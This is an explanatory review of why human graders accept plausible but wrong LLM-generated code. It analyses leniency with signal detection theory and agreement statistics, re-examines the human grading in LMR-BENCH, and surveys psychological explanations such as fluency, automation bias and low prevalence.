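# Why human graders accept wrong code that looks plausible: the evidence on annotator leniency

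## What it means for a grader to be lenient, and how leniency is measured

People often judge whether code written by large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, is correct. A researcher, teacher or professional developer reads the problem statement and the model's solution, then gives a verdict. Graders are lenient if they tend to err towards acceptance, measured against a stated standard of correctness. The opposite tendency is called severity. The question of whether graders of AI-written code are lenient arises partly from *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports that its graders often labelled unfamiliar but plausible solutions "logically correct" even when the output was wrong.

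The benchmark LMR-BENCH, a fixed set of 28 tasks for comparing AI systems, gives a fair idea of what a grader may face. In each task, the model receives a research paper on language models, the paper's code with one or more functions blanked out, and instructions for writing the missing part. The tasks come from 23 papers. To judge an answer, a grader must work out what the paper's method requires and then whether the model's code does it.

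The share of solutions that human graders accept may become the model's benchmark score. Developers may also test an LLM judge (a large language model asked to grade a solution) by comparing its verdicts with the human ones, and a lenient human then makes an accurate judge look harsh. The human verdicts may also be used as a training signal, which rewards the model for any solution the grader accepts, even if it is wrong.

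### Why people grade code that a machine could test

Unit tests are small programs that run code on a fixed input and check the output. They are easy to rerun, but human graders are still useful because tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of. LMR-BENCH has around three test cases per task, and Yan and colleagues note that tests miss poor readability, departures from style and small differences in meaning that don't cause a failure. In *Rubric Is All You Need*, a study of automatic grading for programming courses, Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025) point out that good test suites take instructors a lot of work, and that grading by tests gives zero marks to a program with one minor slip. People are also needed to check the automatic methods. Yan and colleagues scored every solution with both unit tests and an LLM judge, then had human graders assess the two.

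Calling any of these graders lenient requires a standard to compare them with. Psychologists who study employee ratings faced this problem long ago. *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency* (McNeal, 2019) describes how Kingsbury was warning of "high markers" and "low markers" by 1922, and how Guilford argued in 1954 that the tendency was a stable trait of the person and not just a product of the rating scale. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) trace "lenient" to Kneeland in 1929 and "severe" to Ford in 1931. They also found that researchers defined the words differently. Some called ratings lenient if they were higher than the employee's true performance warranted. Others called them lenient if their average was above the midpoint of the scale. The second definition is far easier to apply, since nobody has access to true performance, but it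 assumes that the average employee belongs in the middle.

The midpoint definition of leniency doesn't work for code. A grader who passes 60 solutions out of 100 is generous if 40 are correct and harsh if 80 are. Leniency has to be measured against a gold label, the verdict that a study treats as true, which comes from thorough tests or careful work by experts.

Gold labels can be wrong in either direction. If a faulty function happens to give the right output on all three test inputs, its gold label is "correct", and a careful grader who spots the fault looks severe. If a test accepts only one form of output where the problem allows several, a grader who accepts a correct solution in another form looks lenient. Suppose 40 of 100 solutions are correct but the tests wrongly fail 6 of them. A grader who makes no mistakes accepts all 40, including 6 of the 66 labeled "wrong", and so gets a false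 acceptance rate of 9%.

Pathak and colleagues define leniency as the average of a grader's mark minus the expert mark, with both rescaled from 0 to 1, so that +1 is total leniency and −1 is total severity. One of their automatic graders, which looked at one item of the marking scheme at a time, scored −0.329 on a 35-mark exam, meaning that its marks averaged about 11.5 below the experts'. They attribute this to the grader's stricter criteria, but they also describe the human marking of that exam as "relatively lenient". We cannot tell from a signed difference how much of the gap comes from the machine's severity and how much from the experts' generosity.

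### Measuring leniency

From here on, we assume that the gold labels are right. Two proportions then summarize a grader's decisions on a set of solutions. H is the share of correct solutions that the grader accepted, and F, the false acceptance rate, is the share of wrong solutions that the grader accepted. The false rejection rate, the share of correct solutions that the grader marked as wrong, is 1 − H.

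Neither proportion measures leniency alone. A high F may come from a grader who accepts on little evidence, or from one who reads carefully but can't tell good code from bad. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the model. Applied to grading, it assumes that each solution gives the grader an impression of correctness, which we can picture as a point on a line. Correct solutions land further up the line on average, but the impressions vary, so the two groups overlap. The grader accepts whatever lands above a certain point, called the criterion, which represents how much evidence of correctness they require. The distance between the two groups' averages reflects the grader's discrimination, which is how well they tell correct solutions from wrong ones, regardless of how lenient they are.

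The formulas use a function z, which turns a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal (bell-shaped) curve. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

d′ measures how well a grader can tell the two groups apart, in standard deviations, and is 0 for a grader who cannot distinguish them. The criterion c is 0 when the grader's cut-off lies midway between the two groups, negative when the grader is biased towards "yes, this is correct", and positive when the grader is biased towards "no".

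Now take 100 solutions, of which 40 are correct, and two invented graders.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted (of 40) | 36 | 31 |
| Wrong solutions accepted (of 60) | 24 | 13 |
| H | 0.90 | 0.775 |
| F (false acceptance rate) | 0.40 | 0.217 |
| False rejection rate | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| c | −0.51 | 0.01 |
| Verdicts that match the gold label | 72 | 78 |
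| Success rate reported for the model | 60% | 44% |

The two graders are equally good at telling correct code from wrong code. With a d′ near 1.54, either of them, shown one correct and one wrong solution side by side, should pick the correct one about 86% of the time. They differ only in how much evidence they require before accepting a solution, and that difference alone moves the model's reported success rate from 44% to 60%, when the true rate is 40%. Percent correct would be misleading here because it makes B look like the better reader of code. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the proportion of correct answers mixes discrimination and bias.

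B also overstates the model's success a little, despite having almost no bias by the measure c, because there are more wrong solutions to accept by mistake (60) than correct ones to reject by mistake (40). If only 10 of the 100 solutions were correct and both graders kept the same H and F, A would report a success rate of 45% and B about 27%. The same grader therefore inflates a weak model's score more than a strong one's, which matters when comparing models. A statistical correction is possible if H and F are known.

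Is c = 0 the right place to be, then? Not in general. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the threshold that maximises expected value. There the thing to detect is an error, so the sign of c is reversed and a lenient checker has a positive c. Turned round to fit the acceptance of solutions, the rule is to accept when the grader's impression is at least β times as likely to come from a correct solution as from a wrong one, where

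β = (share wrong / share correct) × (value of a right rejection + cost of a false acceptance) / (value of a right acceptance + cost of a false rejection)

With 60 wrong solutions, 40 correct ones and equal stakes for every outcome, β is 1.5. The natural logarithm of β equals c times d′, so the best c for our two graders is about +0.26, which is slightly severe. If a false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection, as it might for code that controls something dangerous, the best c is higher. On this view, over-reliance on AI is a criterion "too lenient for the stakes", so whether a given c is too lenient can depend on the job.

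When a grader accepts every correct solution or rejects every wrong one, z is infinite. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the most common correction changes only the extreme rates, so that 0 acceptances out of 60 becomes 0.5 out of 60, and 40 out of 40 becomes 39.5 out of 40. They add that it may be more satisfactory to add 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total, whether or not any rate is extreme. A more serious problem is that d′ is independent of the criterion only if impressions of correct and of wrong solutions both follow normal curves with the same spread. Yes-or-no verdicts cannot test that assumption. To test it, graders would have to rate their confidence on a scale, so that a researcher could compute H and F at several cut-offs and compare them with the values the theory predicts. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal-spread assumption as particularly suspect.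 It seems doubtful for code too, since wrong solutions range from obvious nonsense to a single misplaced index, so small differences in d′ or c between studies don't deserve much weight.

### Three things that look like generosity

A grader who passes a wrong solution may have a low criterion, accepting the solution despite doubts they had or would have had on a second look. This is leniency in the narrow sense, and instructions and incentives affect it. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the wording of the instructions about reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants.

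A grader may also accept wrong code because they never noticed the fault. Reminding them to be strict would mostly make them reject more correct solutions as well. This is a problem of discrimination, and fixing it takes better information or more skill. The distinction matters in factory inspection, where inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in criterion, not a loss of sensitivity. The remedies based on this finding would have failed if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing faults.

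When the wrong solutions are plausible, c does not cleanly separate these two causes. For example, if grader B's 60 wrong solutions were replaced with subtler ones, B might accept 27 of them instead of 13, while keeping the same criterion and still accepting 31 of the 40 correct solutions. Discrimination would drop from 1.54 to 0.88, as it should. But c would also drop, from about 0 to −0.31, because it measures the criterion's distance from the midpoint between the two groups, and that midpoint has moved up towards the correct solutions. Anyone who looked only at c would conclude that B had become more generous. A better check is whether acceptance of correct solutions rose along with F, the acceptance of wrong ones. If both rose, the criterion probably fell, but if only F rose, the grader probably missed the faults.

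The remaining possibility is that the grader saw the fault and thought it didn't matter. Pathak and colleagues give an example from their Java exam, where a student's method for reading a file begins with a line that creates a list in a way the language forbids. The code won't compile, so it would fail a unit test. The human graders gave it 8 marks out of 9 because the other steps were right and the marking scheme rewarded each step separately. That mark is very generous if the standard is working code, but it is accurate under the standard the graders were applying.

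LMR-BENCH has the same ambiguity in its categories, which are "completely correct", "logically incorrect" and, in between, sound logic with a faulty implementation. Anyone who wants a single pass rate must decide whether the middle category counts as a pass, and the false acceptance rate depends heavily on that choice. Neither d′ nor c can settle the question, because both are calculated against a standard that has already been chosen, so one has to find out what the graders thought they were judging.

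### Why agreement between graders cannot reveal a shared leniency

Many studies have no gold label and instead report how much their graders agreed with one another. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two graders gave the same verdict. But some agreement arises by chance, especially when one verdict is much more common. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two people assigning labels at random in that proportion would agree 90.5% of the time.

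Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two graders would agree if each gave verdicts at random, at their own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a third grader, C, accepts 36 correct and 24 wrong solutions, as A does, and gives the same verdict as A on 90 of the 100 solutions. Each accepts 60%, so expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and kappa is 0.79. A and B agree on at most 84 solutions, which happens if A accepts every solution that B accepts, and kappa is then 0.69. A project manager who kept the two graders with the best agreement would keep A and C, who are lenient, and drop B, whose verdicts are more accurate.

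Refining kappa will not fix this, because its formula does not include the gold label. Reversing every gold label would leave kappa unchanged. Artstein and Poesio note that witnesses to an event "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, lists several ways annotators can agree and still be wrong. Biased or oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement, as can a group of experts with similar backgrounds and, potentially, tight deadlines, which encourage superficial judgements. Errors of this kind push verdicts in a consistent direction, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that annotation errors can bias a study's conclusions even when accuracy and agreement are both high.

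Agreement studies can expose differences in leniency between annotators. In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of news articles marked for wording that may bias the reader, one annotator found negativity bias in 24 of 50 articles and the other in 11. Kappa was 0.47, and the paper attributes the disagreement to a difference in threshold. If both annotators had used the lower threshold, they would have disagreed much less, and the threshold would have been harder to notice.

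Agreement between graders is least informative when they accept nearly everything. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic advice that language models give to Indian users, had validators check translations into Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The validators approved almost all the translations. This can push kappa towards 0 however often validators agree, so the study reported a different coefficient that depends only on observed agreement and the number of categories. That is a reasonable response to a known defect of kappa, and the translations may well have been good. But two validators who approved every translation without reading it would get a perfect score, because with two categories the coefficient is twice the observed agreement minus 1.

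## The observation that raised the question: human grading in the LMR-BENCH study

Yan and colleagues presented LMR-BENCH in November 2025 at EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, after releasing a first version in June. The study tested whether language models can turn a research paper into working code, with human grading as a secondary check on the automatic scores. It used three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, in two ways. In one, the model received the paper and the relevant code in a single prompt. In the other, it worked through OpenHands, a program that lets a model open files and run commands. Testing each model both ways on 28 tasks gave 168 solutions. Newer models have long overtaken these three, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison between three ways of marking the same code is still useful.

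### How the solutions were marked

Annotators wrote the unit tests by running each paper's original code and recording its outputs. A checking function for each task compares a solution's outputs with the recorded ones, allowing some tolerance where requiring an exact match would be unreasonable. A solution passes only if it passes every test for its task.

The LLM judge reads the task instructions, the reference solution (the original code, known to be correct) and the model's solution, without running any code. It is prompted to look for small deviations such as off-by-one errors and missing checks. It then picks one of the three categories and gives two to four reasons.

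The human graders chose from the same three categories and wrote a brief justification for each choice. They took about ten minutes per solution, or about 28 hours for the whole set if each solution had one grader. All were well qualified, meeting at least two of three criteria: a PhD or several publications, two recent first-author papers at leading venues, and experience reviewing for such venues. Yan and colleagues do not say whether the graders saw the reference solution, ran the code or knew the test results, any of which could change a verdict.

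Yan and colleagues found the graders more open than the judge to unusual implementations, but also "bold". They add that graders called unfamiliar but plausible solutions "logically correct", especially when the code did not seem to follow the instructions fully. That is odd, since departing from the instructions ought to count against a solution. Graders may have used "logically correct" as a middle category for code they couldn't confirm was right but didn't feel able to call wrong.

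The remark is an impression, though, and no data support the word "unfamiliar". Yan and colleagues did not ask graders whether they had seen an approach before, or compare verdicts on familiar and unfamiliar solutions.

### The middle category

Each setting has 28 solutions, so the published percentages convert back into whole numbers. Added up over the six settings, they are:

| | Human graders | LLM judge | Unit tests |
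|---|---|---|---|
| Completely correct / passed | 52 (31%) | 31 (18%) | 61 (36%) |
| Sound logic, faulty implementation | 39 (23%) | 27 (16%) | – |
| Logically incorrect / failed | 77 (46%) | 110 (65%) | 107 (64%) |

If only "completely correct" counts as a pass, the graders don't look lenient, since they passed fewer solutions than the unit tests did. If the middle category counts too, they accepted 91 solutions (54%), against 58 (35%) for the judge and 61 for the tests. So the generosity that Yan and colleagues noticed is mostly in the middle category.

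These totals only set limits on the false acceptance rate, because they don't show which solutions the graders accepted. With o4-mini in OpenHands, graders called 11 solutions completely correct when only 10 had passed the tests, so at least one failing solution got the top verdict. The table is also consistent with all 52 "completely correct" solutions having failed. If we take the tests as the gold label, the false acceptance rate under the strict reading could be anywhere from 1% to 49%. It is presumably well below 49%, but the table doesn't show how far below.

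Under the broad reading, graders put at least 30 of the 107 failing solutions (28%) in one of the upper two categories, which fits the remark about wrong output. These grades aren't necessarily mistakes, since the middle category is for code that has sound logic but doesn't work. To show leniency, one would have to show that the logic was unsound, which a unit test can't do.

The gap between graders and judge may also come partly from wording. Yan and colleagues define a solution as logically incorrect if its logic is so flawed that even a perfect implementation could not give correct results. The judge's prompt has a lower bar for the same category: the core algorithm "deviates from the specification and produces wrong results". The prompt also describes the middle category as correct logic with "subtle errors", which leaves no obvious place for sound logic with a glaring bug. Yan and colleagues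 mention uniform criteria for the human graders but don't print them. If the graders worked from the definition in the paper, they had good reason to use the middle category more than the judge did. (Better-written categories are one of the remedies discussed later.)

The judge seems strict even compared with the tests. It gave a rating below "completely correct" to at least 30 solutions that passed every test, and it rated at least 8 of those logically incorrect. Yan and colleagues' explanation is that the judge looks for similarity to the reference solution and so rejects correct code that takes a different approach. Some of these solutions may instead have had real faults that the three tests missed.

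### How often graders and judge agreed

Yan and colleagues report that the graders and the judge gave the same verdict on 62.5% of the 168 solutions (105) and directly contradicted each other on 9.5% (16). If a direct contradiction means that one side chose "completely correct" and the other "logically incorrect", they differed by one category on the remaining 47. Given how often each side used each category, kappa is about 0.38, which indicates modest agreement.

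Yan and colleagues also write that in nearly all disagreements the human marked the solution as correct and the judge did not, with a single opposite case in which the code failed to run. This can't be true of all 63 disagreements. If "completely correct" is worth 2 points, the middle category 1 and "logically incorrect" 0, the graders awarded 143 points in total and the judge 89, a gap of 54. Had the grader given the higher score in every disagreement, the gap would have been 79 (2 points for each of the 16 direct contradictions and 1 for each of the other 47). For the gap to be 54, the judge must have given the higher score in about 12 of the 63. "Nearly all" therefore seems to describe only the 16 direct contradictions. The graders were still clearly more lenient overall, giving the higher score in roughly four disagreements in five, but the pattern is weaker than the paper's wording suggests.

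A few lines later, LMR-BENCH reports that agreement "exceeds 70%", which doesn't match 62.5%. The higher figure may come from merging two of the categories, since that can only raise agreement, but the paper doesn't explain it there.

The disagreements were also unevenly spread among the graders. Yan and colleagues mention four human annotators at this point in the paper, two of whom conflicted with the judge in 16% of cases on average, mainly over specific papers. If the four shared the work equally, those two account for about 13 of the 16 direct contradictions. They may have been given harder papers rather than being more lenient. Each task also had six solutions, so a grader who misread one paper and marked all six could produce several contradictions from one misunderstanding. The effective sample size is therefore closer to 28, the number of tasks, than to 168, the number of verdicts.

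An overall agreement figure doesn't show this kind of clustering. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) makes the same point about human raters on three benchmarks used to test LLM judges. Consensus was low on only 3–12% of the items in a benchmark of code summaries, but on 45–50% in a benchmark of commit messages.

It is also unclear who the graders were. Yan and colleagues describe 12 researchers who were both co-authors and annotators, a panel of 30 specialists from various institutions, and, when discussing disagreements, "the four annotators". They also state that co-authors did all the human annotation and evaluation. People who helped build a benchmark may know its reference solutions unusually well, which could make them better than outside graders at spotting faults, and they may not have graded blind. Yan and colleagues don't report how often two graders agreed on the same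 solution.

### A plausible mistake: dividing by beta

One of the tasks comes from the paper that introduced direct preference optimization, a way of training a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. The task is to write the function that calculates the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The function compares the model being trained with a frozen earlier copy of it. Let Δ be how much more strongly the trained model favours the preferred answer over the other one than the frozen copy does, measured in log probabilities. The correct loss for a pair is

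loss = −log σ(β × Δ)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that typically lies between 0.1 and 0.5. OpenHands, running o4-mini, produced a function that calculates

loss = −log σ(Δ / β)

The two formulas give these results:

| Δ | β | Correct loss | Loss from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.668 | 0.0067 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.576 | 0.313 |
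| 0.5 | 1 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 0 | any | 0.693 | 0.693 |

With β at 0.1, the loss is about a hundredth of what it should be, so the pair would count as almost fully learned in training when the model had barely begun to favour the right answer. But a grader in a hurry might well test the function with β = 1, where multiplying and dividing give the same result, and the code would pass. It would also pass if the grader used two identical models, as at the start of training, because Δ is then 0 and β has no effect.

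Reading the code is not much safer. The agent's version calculates a score for each answer and then subtracts one from the other, whereas the reference solution subtracts first, but the loss is the same either way. The agent also left out two optional features, which the instructions allowed. Someone comparing the two versions line by line therefore has to notice one wrong division, by β, among several harmless differences. That division can also seem reasonable, because the method defines an answer's reward as β times a difference in log probabilities, and anyone working backwards from the reward to that difference would divide by β.

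In another of the paper's examples, GPT-4o wrote a related loss function and made the same mistake of dividing by β instead of multiplying. Yan and colleagues' comment on the example mentions only that the code ignores one of its required options. They may have picked the fault that suited the error type they were illustrating, but a reader who relied on the comment would miss the division error.

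How to categorize the preference-loss code depends on what counts as its logic. If the logic is the formula, then the logic is wrong. If it is the general plan of comparing two answers, allowing for the frozen copy and applying σ, then the logic is sound and the misuse of β is an implementation error. Yan and colleagues attribute the error to incomplete comprehension of the problem, not weak coding, which suggests the harsher reading, but a reasonable grader could still choose the middle category. The researchers don't report how the human graders or the judge marked this solution, so it shows how wrong code can look right but is not a documented case of leniency.

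Yan and colleagues attribute 43% of the OpenHands errors to incomplete comprehension. In these cases, the code typically captures the general idea of a method but misses details that the paper only implies. A grader who checks for the general idea will find it in most of these solutions.

### Disputes between people and LLM judges in other studies

Several later studies found people more generous than the LLM judge, as in LMR-BENCH. The closest in subject is *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026), which tested tools that search code for security flaws. The judge, GPT-5.4, was given the official description of a known flaw and the change that fixed it, and decided whether a tool's finding correctly explained the flaw. Two PhD students in security marked 50 randomly chosen findings without seeing the judge's decisions. The students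 agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48. In the other two cases, the students accepted the finding and the judge rejected it.

Two cases are very weak evidence. If disputes were equally likely to go either way, there would be a one-in-four chance that the human accepted and the judge rejected in both. More informatively, Liu and Böhme also checked every match that the judge had accepted in the whole evaluation, and overturned only one. They did not check all its rejections in the same way, so the total number of wrong rejections is unknown. They also use the students' verdicts as the gold label, so both disputes count as errors by the judge. Nothing in the study suggests that the students were wrong.

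Humans were much more clearly the lenient graders in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions. Two of its authors rated GPT-4o's answers with access to the official answers and the relevant legal documents. In 10.8% of cases the humans accepted an answer that the LLM judge rejected, and in 0.9% the reverse happened. The judge tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but left something out, so the disagreement seems to be about how complete an answer must be rather than about errors the humans missed. In *The Culture Within* (2026), people and two LLM judges decided whether a model's response fitted a documented cultural norm. One judge was stricter than the human annotators in 13 of their 15 disagreements, and the other was stricter in 12 of 14.

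An overly strict LLM judge would produce this pattern even if the humans made no mistakes, and there is independent evidence that LLM judges of code can be too strict. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) measured LLM judges against test results and found that they all underestimated the correctness of code written by people. Some judges flagged elements that were not visible in the code they were shown, though these belonged to the language's standard library. Others marked code down for reasons unrelated to correctness. In a few cases, the judge was right and the tests had passed faulty code.

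More recent models differ widely in how often they reject correct work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarizes RTLReview-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Mahmud in which twelve models reviewed correct and faulty versions of the same hardware designs. Simulations confirmed which versions were faulty. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Whether a human grader looks lenient could therefore depend on which model they are compared with.

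Other studies have found LLM judges more lenient than people. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), twelve people and three LLM judges assessed 24 explanations of why a program had failed. All three judges passed explanations more often than the people did. The difference was largest on whether an explanation was brief enough, where the judges passed about 90% and the people 58%. Brevity is a matter of taste, so this difference is weak evidence of how people or LLM judges would grade wrong code.

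A Google study, *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), is harder to dismiss. It collected 115 machine-written patches, or proposed changes to existing programs, for 48 bugs. Three raters marked each patch as valid or invalid using a written list of requirements for that bug, and resolved disagreements by discussion. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used the same list. It disagreed with the raters on 25 patches, 22 of which it accepted and they rejected.

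One likely reason the lean reversed is the choice of patches. All 115 had already passed the test that exposed the bug, so the set contained few obvious failures, and the judge had to assess the kind of plausible code that is supposed to mislead people. The humans also applied requirements beyond whether the code worked. For example, nine of the 25 disputes were about whether to accept unnecessary changes. Of the judge's 22 extra acceptances, 14 were on patches that had divided the human raters before their discussion.

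The balance of disagreements also depended on what the judge was given. Shi and colleagues repeated the exercise with a draft list of requirements, written by a language model and not yet corrected by developers. The list often included details of the known fix, and the judge rejected many valid alternatives. The published precision and recall imply that it accepted about 19 patches that the humans rejected and rejected about 15 that they accepted, which is close to even. When the judge had the known fix instead of a list, the figures were about 29 and 7. This setup is the nearest equivalent to the LMR-BENCH judge, which also worked from a reference solution, but here the judge was far more lenient than the humans. A reference solution therefore does not by itself make a judge stricter than human graders. The direction of the disagreements also can't show which side was wrong; determining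 that requires code whose faults are known in advance, as in the controlled experiments described later.

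## Theories of why an unsure grader says yes

A grader can pass a lot of wrong code without being generous. Imagine one who looks for a fault in each solution, rejects the solution on finding one, and accepts it if nothing has turned up when time runs out. If this grader finds faults at an average rate of r per minute, the chance of missing a fault in t minutes is

chance of a miss = exp(−rt)

Suppose that 40 of 100 solutions are correct and the grader spends ten minutes on each, roughly what the LMR-BENCH graders spent. The two values of r below, one for familiar code and one for unfamiliar, are invented.

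| | Familiar code | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|
| r (faults found per minute) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| False acceptance rate | 5% | 61% |
| Solutions accepted (of 100) | 43 | 76 |
| Chance that an accepted solution is correct | 93% | 52% |

The two columns differ only in the grader's ability to find faults. In both, the grader follows the same rule, spends the same time and accepts every correct solution. The grader would need an hour per solution to get the false acceptance rate for unfamiliar code down to 5%.

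In the model, the grader never imagines a fault that isn't there, so there are no false rejections. All faults in the model are equally hard to find, whereas in practice a given grader would never find some faults, however long they looked. The model's grader also uses the full ten minutes and accepts when the time is up.

That last assumption matters most. A grader could instead look for confirmation that a solution is right, and reject it after ten minutes without any. If r = 0.05 is now the rate of finding confirmation, then by the same formula this grader rejects 61% of the correct solutions and accepts none of the wrong ones. Unfamiliar code makes both graders unsure, but their different defaults make the first lenient and the second severe.

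Accepting can be a reasonable default. If accepting wrong code and rejecting correct code are equally bad, a grader should accept whenever a solution is more likely right than wrong. For the unfamiliar code, the probability that the solution is right starts at 40%, rises as the grader searches without finding an error, and passes 50% after about eight minutes. Accepting is therefore slightly better after ten minutes, but a grader who gave up after five should reject.

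Real programmers do find some faults far more often than others. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code passed the visible checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants caught and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, with success ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If they had searched equally long on both, r would have to be more than 15 times higher for the easier defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 where they missed it, but the longer time includes fixing the code, so it doesn't prove that searching longer helped. The model also leaves out the step of recognising what the evidence means. On 35 tasks participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but on five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

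*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that knowledge matters more than effort in catching errors. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. In fact, the researchers had written the figures themselves. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions count. On average, they spent as long on the figures they got wrong as on those they got right.

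### Easy reading and the habit of belief

Experiments suggest that people treat processing fluency, the ease with which they take in information, as a sign of truth. *Processing of veracity cues* describes a 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz, in which people judged factual statements printed in black or yellow on a white background. They judged the yellow statements, which were hard to read, true about as often as chance would predict, and the black ones true more often than that, whether or not they were true. A review, *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, lists a similar result for aphorisms, which people judged more accurate when they rhymed.

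Code from language models often has a tidy layout, sensible names and helpful comments even when it is wrong, so fluency, or how easy the code is to read, could help explain why graders pass plausible solutions. It doesn't explain well why they would pass unfamiliar ones, because unfamiliar code is harder to read and should therefore seem less correct. Graders can also run the code or work through an example, and this better evidence should weaken the effect of a first impression.

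A more radical idea is that people at first believe whatever they understand, and that disbelief takes extra work. *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) traces this view to Spinoza and reports three experiments in which people saw false information about a criminal defendant or a college student. Distraction and time pressure made people believe the information and use it when they recommended a sentence or said how much they liked the student. By analogy, a hurried grader might accept a solution because they never got as far as doubting it.

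Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, offer a different explanation. They showed 82 students silent clips of people speaking, each followed by the word "truth" or "lie". To distract the students, a tone sounded during some labels and they had to press a key. Later, they saw a still image of each speaker and had to recall the label. Students who could answer only "truth" or "lie" chose "truth" for 56% of the clips with interrupted labels and 47% of the others. For students who could also answer "unsure", the figures were 51% and 48%, excluding "unsure" answers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

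Street and Kingstone conclude that people who are unsure but have to answer guess from what is usually the case, rather than believing automatically. Since people usually tell the truth, they tend to guess that a statement is true. Police officers, who often expect suspects to lie, tend towards disbelief. The deception researcher Timothy Levine came to a similar view. He first attributed the tendency to believe to lazy thinking, but now considers it "functional, adaptive, and conducive to correct inference".

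The experiment tested memory for a label, which is very different from reading code. Still, the two explanations lead to different predictions about grading. If belief is automatic, adding an "unsure" option shouldn't reduce leniency. If graders are guessing, the option should reduce it, and the direction of their guesses should depend on how good they expect the solutions to be. Most of the solutions in LMR-BENCH failed the unit tests, so an unsure grader who knew that should have guessed "wrong". Guessing can explain leniency there only if the graders expected the models to do better than they did.

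### Relying on the machine

Graders may also accept code because a machine produced it or because automatic checks found no problems. This is called automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues, who defined it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, where they follow the system's wrong advice.

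Both occurred in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns about mistakes in prescriptions. Prescribing errors fell by 58.8% when the software was right and rose by 86.6% when it was wrong. Participants missed 28.7% more errors when the software failed to give a warning than when they had no software.

For graders of code, passing tests could have the same effect as a missing warning. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that the visible checks covered only basic functionality, but one still said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that the extra care wears off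 quickly.

In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, the first three AI suggestions were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this made no reliable difference to how people handled the next seven. That result doesn't fit a simple account of growing trust. People's general attitudes towards AI were a better predictor. Those who were more favourable accepted more wrong suggestions, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Nobody was told that the suggestions came from a person, so the experiment can't separate trust in machines from a willingness to accept any ready-made answer.

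People can also distrust machines. Beck and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performed better than humans overall. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. It is therefore hard to predict how graders will treat code just from knowing that an AI wrote it.

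### When faults are rare

People searching for something often miss it if it seldom appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarizes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This low-prevalence effect matters in airport security and cancer screening, and it could also affect graders of a model that is nearly always right.

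Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. A grader who reacted the same way to rare faults would accept code on less evidence that it was correct, which is leniency in the narrow sense. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

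The effect can't easily explain what happened in LMR-BENCH, where faults were common. It was also larger when people learned after every attempt whether they had been right, and graders usually don't get that feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe classification tasks without such feedback in which people did the opposite, widening their idea of a category as examples of it became rarer. A grader who did this would start calling harmless quirks faults.

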